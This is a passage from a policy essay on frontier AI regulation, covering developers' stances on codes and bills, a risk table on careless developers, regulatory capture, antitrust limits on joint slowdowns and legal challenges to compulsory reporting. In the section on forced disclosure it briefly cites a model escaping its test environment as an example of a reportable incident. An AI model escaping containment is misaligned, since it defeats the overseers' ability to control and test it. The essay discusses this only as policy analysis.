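Nvidia makes those chips, so it has a commercial interest in that dispute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a different argument to reporters in Paris in June 2025. He said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, rather than work "in a dark room" and then declare it safe. Openness does let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed, so his argument favours outside testing more than it opposes it.

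The companies' positions on compulsion vary from one regime to another. Google and OpenAI signed the whole European code and the White House accord, but The Information reports that they and Anthropic are at odds over the Massachusetts proposal. They may object to the four-month schedule or to separate rules in each state, since they have accepted outside audits elsewhere. Meta refused the European code but signed the accord.

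Anthropic has also favoured weaker rules than others wanted. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Because a developer can support one measure and dissent from the next, a count of companies for and against "AI regulation" would mean little.

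### Developers, the public and the careless few

The accord gives the six companies that signed it no authority over a seventh. A poll reported by Hashim and colleagues found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But the public's claim, like that of the people downstream of the ten plants, is based on the danger it faces rather than on its numbers.

A legislature can weigh both sides, so its decision is fairer than a vote by either group alone. Its authority is still incomplete, because SB 53 and the AI Act also bind foreign companies that have no vote in California or Europe. A small developer can realistically choose not to do business there, but a company that needs the world's largest markets hardly can. Foreign companies bound by these laws have a good claim to a hearing and to equal treatment in court.

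Whether a law must bind everybody depends on how the risk is spread among developers. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and outside testing would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each one from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. In the second row of the table, one of the six is much more careless, and its yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if untested.

| | Nobody tested | Five tested, one outside | All six tested |
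|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer equally careful | 11.4% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| The outsider much more careless | 18.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% |

Testing the five willing developers helps in both cases, but when the outsider is much more careless, most of the danger remains until the law covers that developer too. Developers that volunteer for scrutiny are probably not the ones that need it most, so voluntary schemes may look most successful where testing is least needed.

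This supports compulsion, but also raises a problem for laws that exempt small companies. The revenue threshold in SB 53 spares new developers a heavy burden, but it would also spare a reckless developer whose revenue fell below it. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but it would be harder to apply because someone would have to test the model to determine whether the testing requirement covers it.

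Careful developers can also reduce the danger from careless ones. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, safety depends on the best developers as well as the worst, and a rule that slowed only careful companies could leave everyone less protected. This is a strong argument against rules that bind only willing companies, but a weaker one against a short test that covers every developer.

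### Whether incumbents gain

*AI leaders beg*, an Axios report of December 2026, quotes Sacks calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules that govern it, often to keep out competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) finds that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Fixed costs give incumbents an advantage. If each of the three yearly evaluations in Massachusetts cost $2 million, the $6 million total would be 1.2 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.012 percent for one that earned $50 billion. A speed limit could help the leading companies even more, because it might stop a challenger from catching up quickly.

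Incumbents have used safety standards this way before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* that one of the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. Fire safety was a real concern, and the association's standards shaped building codes across the country, so blocking approval was worth the expense to the steel makers.

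A rule can still be good when its supporters have selfish motives. A company might support a good test because it expects its rivals to fail. Legislators can instead ask whether the rule would be worth having if its sponsors gained nothing. They can also examine the details an incumbent would most like to control, such as who chooses the evaluators and whether a new company may prove its safety by a cheaper method. Public money for small developers' tests would remove much of incumbents' advantage without weakening the tests.

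Sacks's charge is partly right about the speed limit, because holding everybody to the same rate of improvement preserves the leaders' lead. It is less persuasive about embedded evaluators, because they would cost the leaders money and expose their mistakes, and a law could start with the largest companies. Anthropic's leaked draft also shows that capture can work in the opposite direction. A company that helps write the law may secure a weak one, which then becomes a reason for Congress not to pass anything stronger.

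### Antitrust and the right to slow down together

Companies might not need a law if they could agree among themselves to slow down, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies could usually share safety test results. An agreement among the leading companies on how fast their products may improve, however, looks much more like a cartel's agreement to limit output.

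Under antitrust law, companies generally cannot justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that it improves safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client before the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and an association could not decide otherwise for its members' customers. The AI companies might argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would hurt people who are not their customers. But they might lose, and a losing company could owe three times the damage it had caused.

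This weakens Sacks's reply to Amodei. Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but also to stop asking for the exemption that might make such an agreement safe to sign. Each company can still slow down alone, just as each hockey player could already choose to wear a helmet alone.

Antitrust law is more lenient toward companies that lobby together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that it does not forbid companies to seek legislation jointly, even if they hope to damage a rival. The case concerned railroads that had campaigned for laws against their competitors in trucking. Frontier developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for rules that bind every developer, but they might break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the same rules voluntarily. This conflicts with the view that compulsion should be a last resort, because it makes seeking compulsion legally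 safer than making a voluntary agreement.

A narrow antitrust exemption would correct it. Saunders writes that Congress has already drafted the antitrust bill the companies asked for. Sacks is right that an exemption could protect a cartel, and customers would have no say in the companies' bargain. Congress could limit the exemption to tests and short waits, require a public official to approve each agreement, and let it expire unless renewed. An assurance contract with those limits would coerce nobody, but it would leave out the careless developer who caused most of the danger in the second row of the table.

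### Challenges to forced disclosure

Developers could challenge reporting duties in American courts under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require plain facts than of laws that require opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for X, Musk's social media company, in its challenge to a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The same court found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess how their services might harm children.

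Both decisions bear on SB 53, since that court also covers California. A report that a model escaped its test environment is a statement of fact, but a published assessment of catastrophic risk involves judgment, and a company might object to discussing a danger it does not believe in. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting each company choose its own methods. The case for compulsion is also stronger for incident reports than for risk assessments, because people at risk have a strong claim to know about an accident that could affect them, but a weaker claim to make a developer that doubts the danger describe it as they do.

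Compulsory reporting can also expose trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its property and compelled it to speak. The Supreme Court considered a similar property claim in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that companies gave the government to sell pesticides. It held that publishing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep them secret, but not if the company had submitted them knowing that officials might publish them.

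Massachusetts has particular reason to be careful about compulsory reporting. A state law once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. In 2002 the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts struck the law down as an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. The companies had been willing to give the state some information in confidence and objected mainly to the threat of publication.

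Confidential reports would avoid much of this trouble. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and why. Evaluators inside a company can check whether those explanations are honest. Reporting confidentially to a regulator is therefore a lighter demand than reporting publicly, and that may matter more to a developer than the difference between a report and a test.
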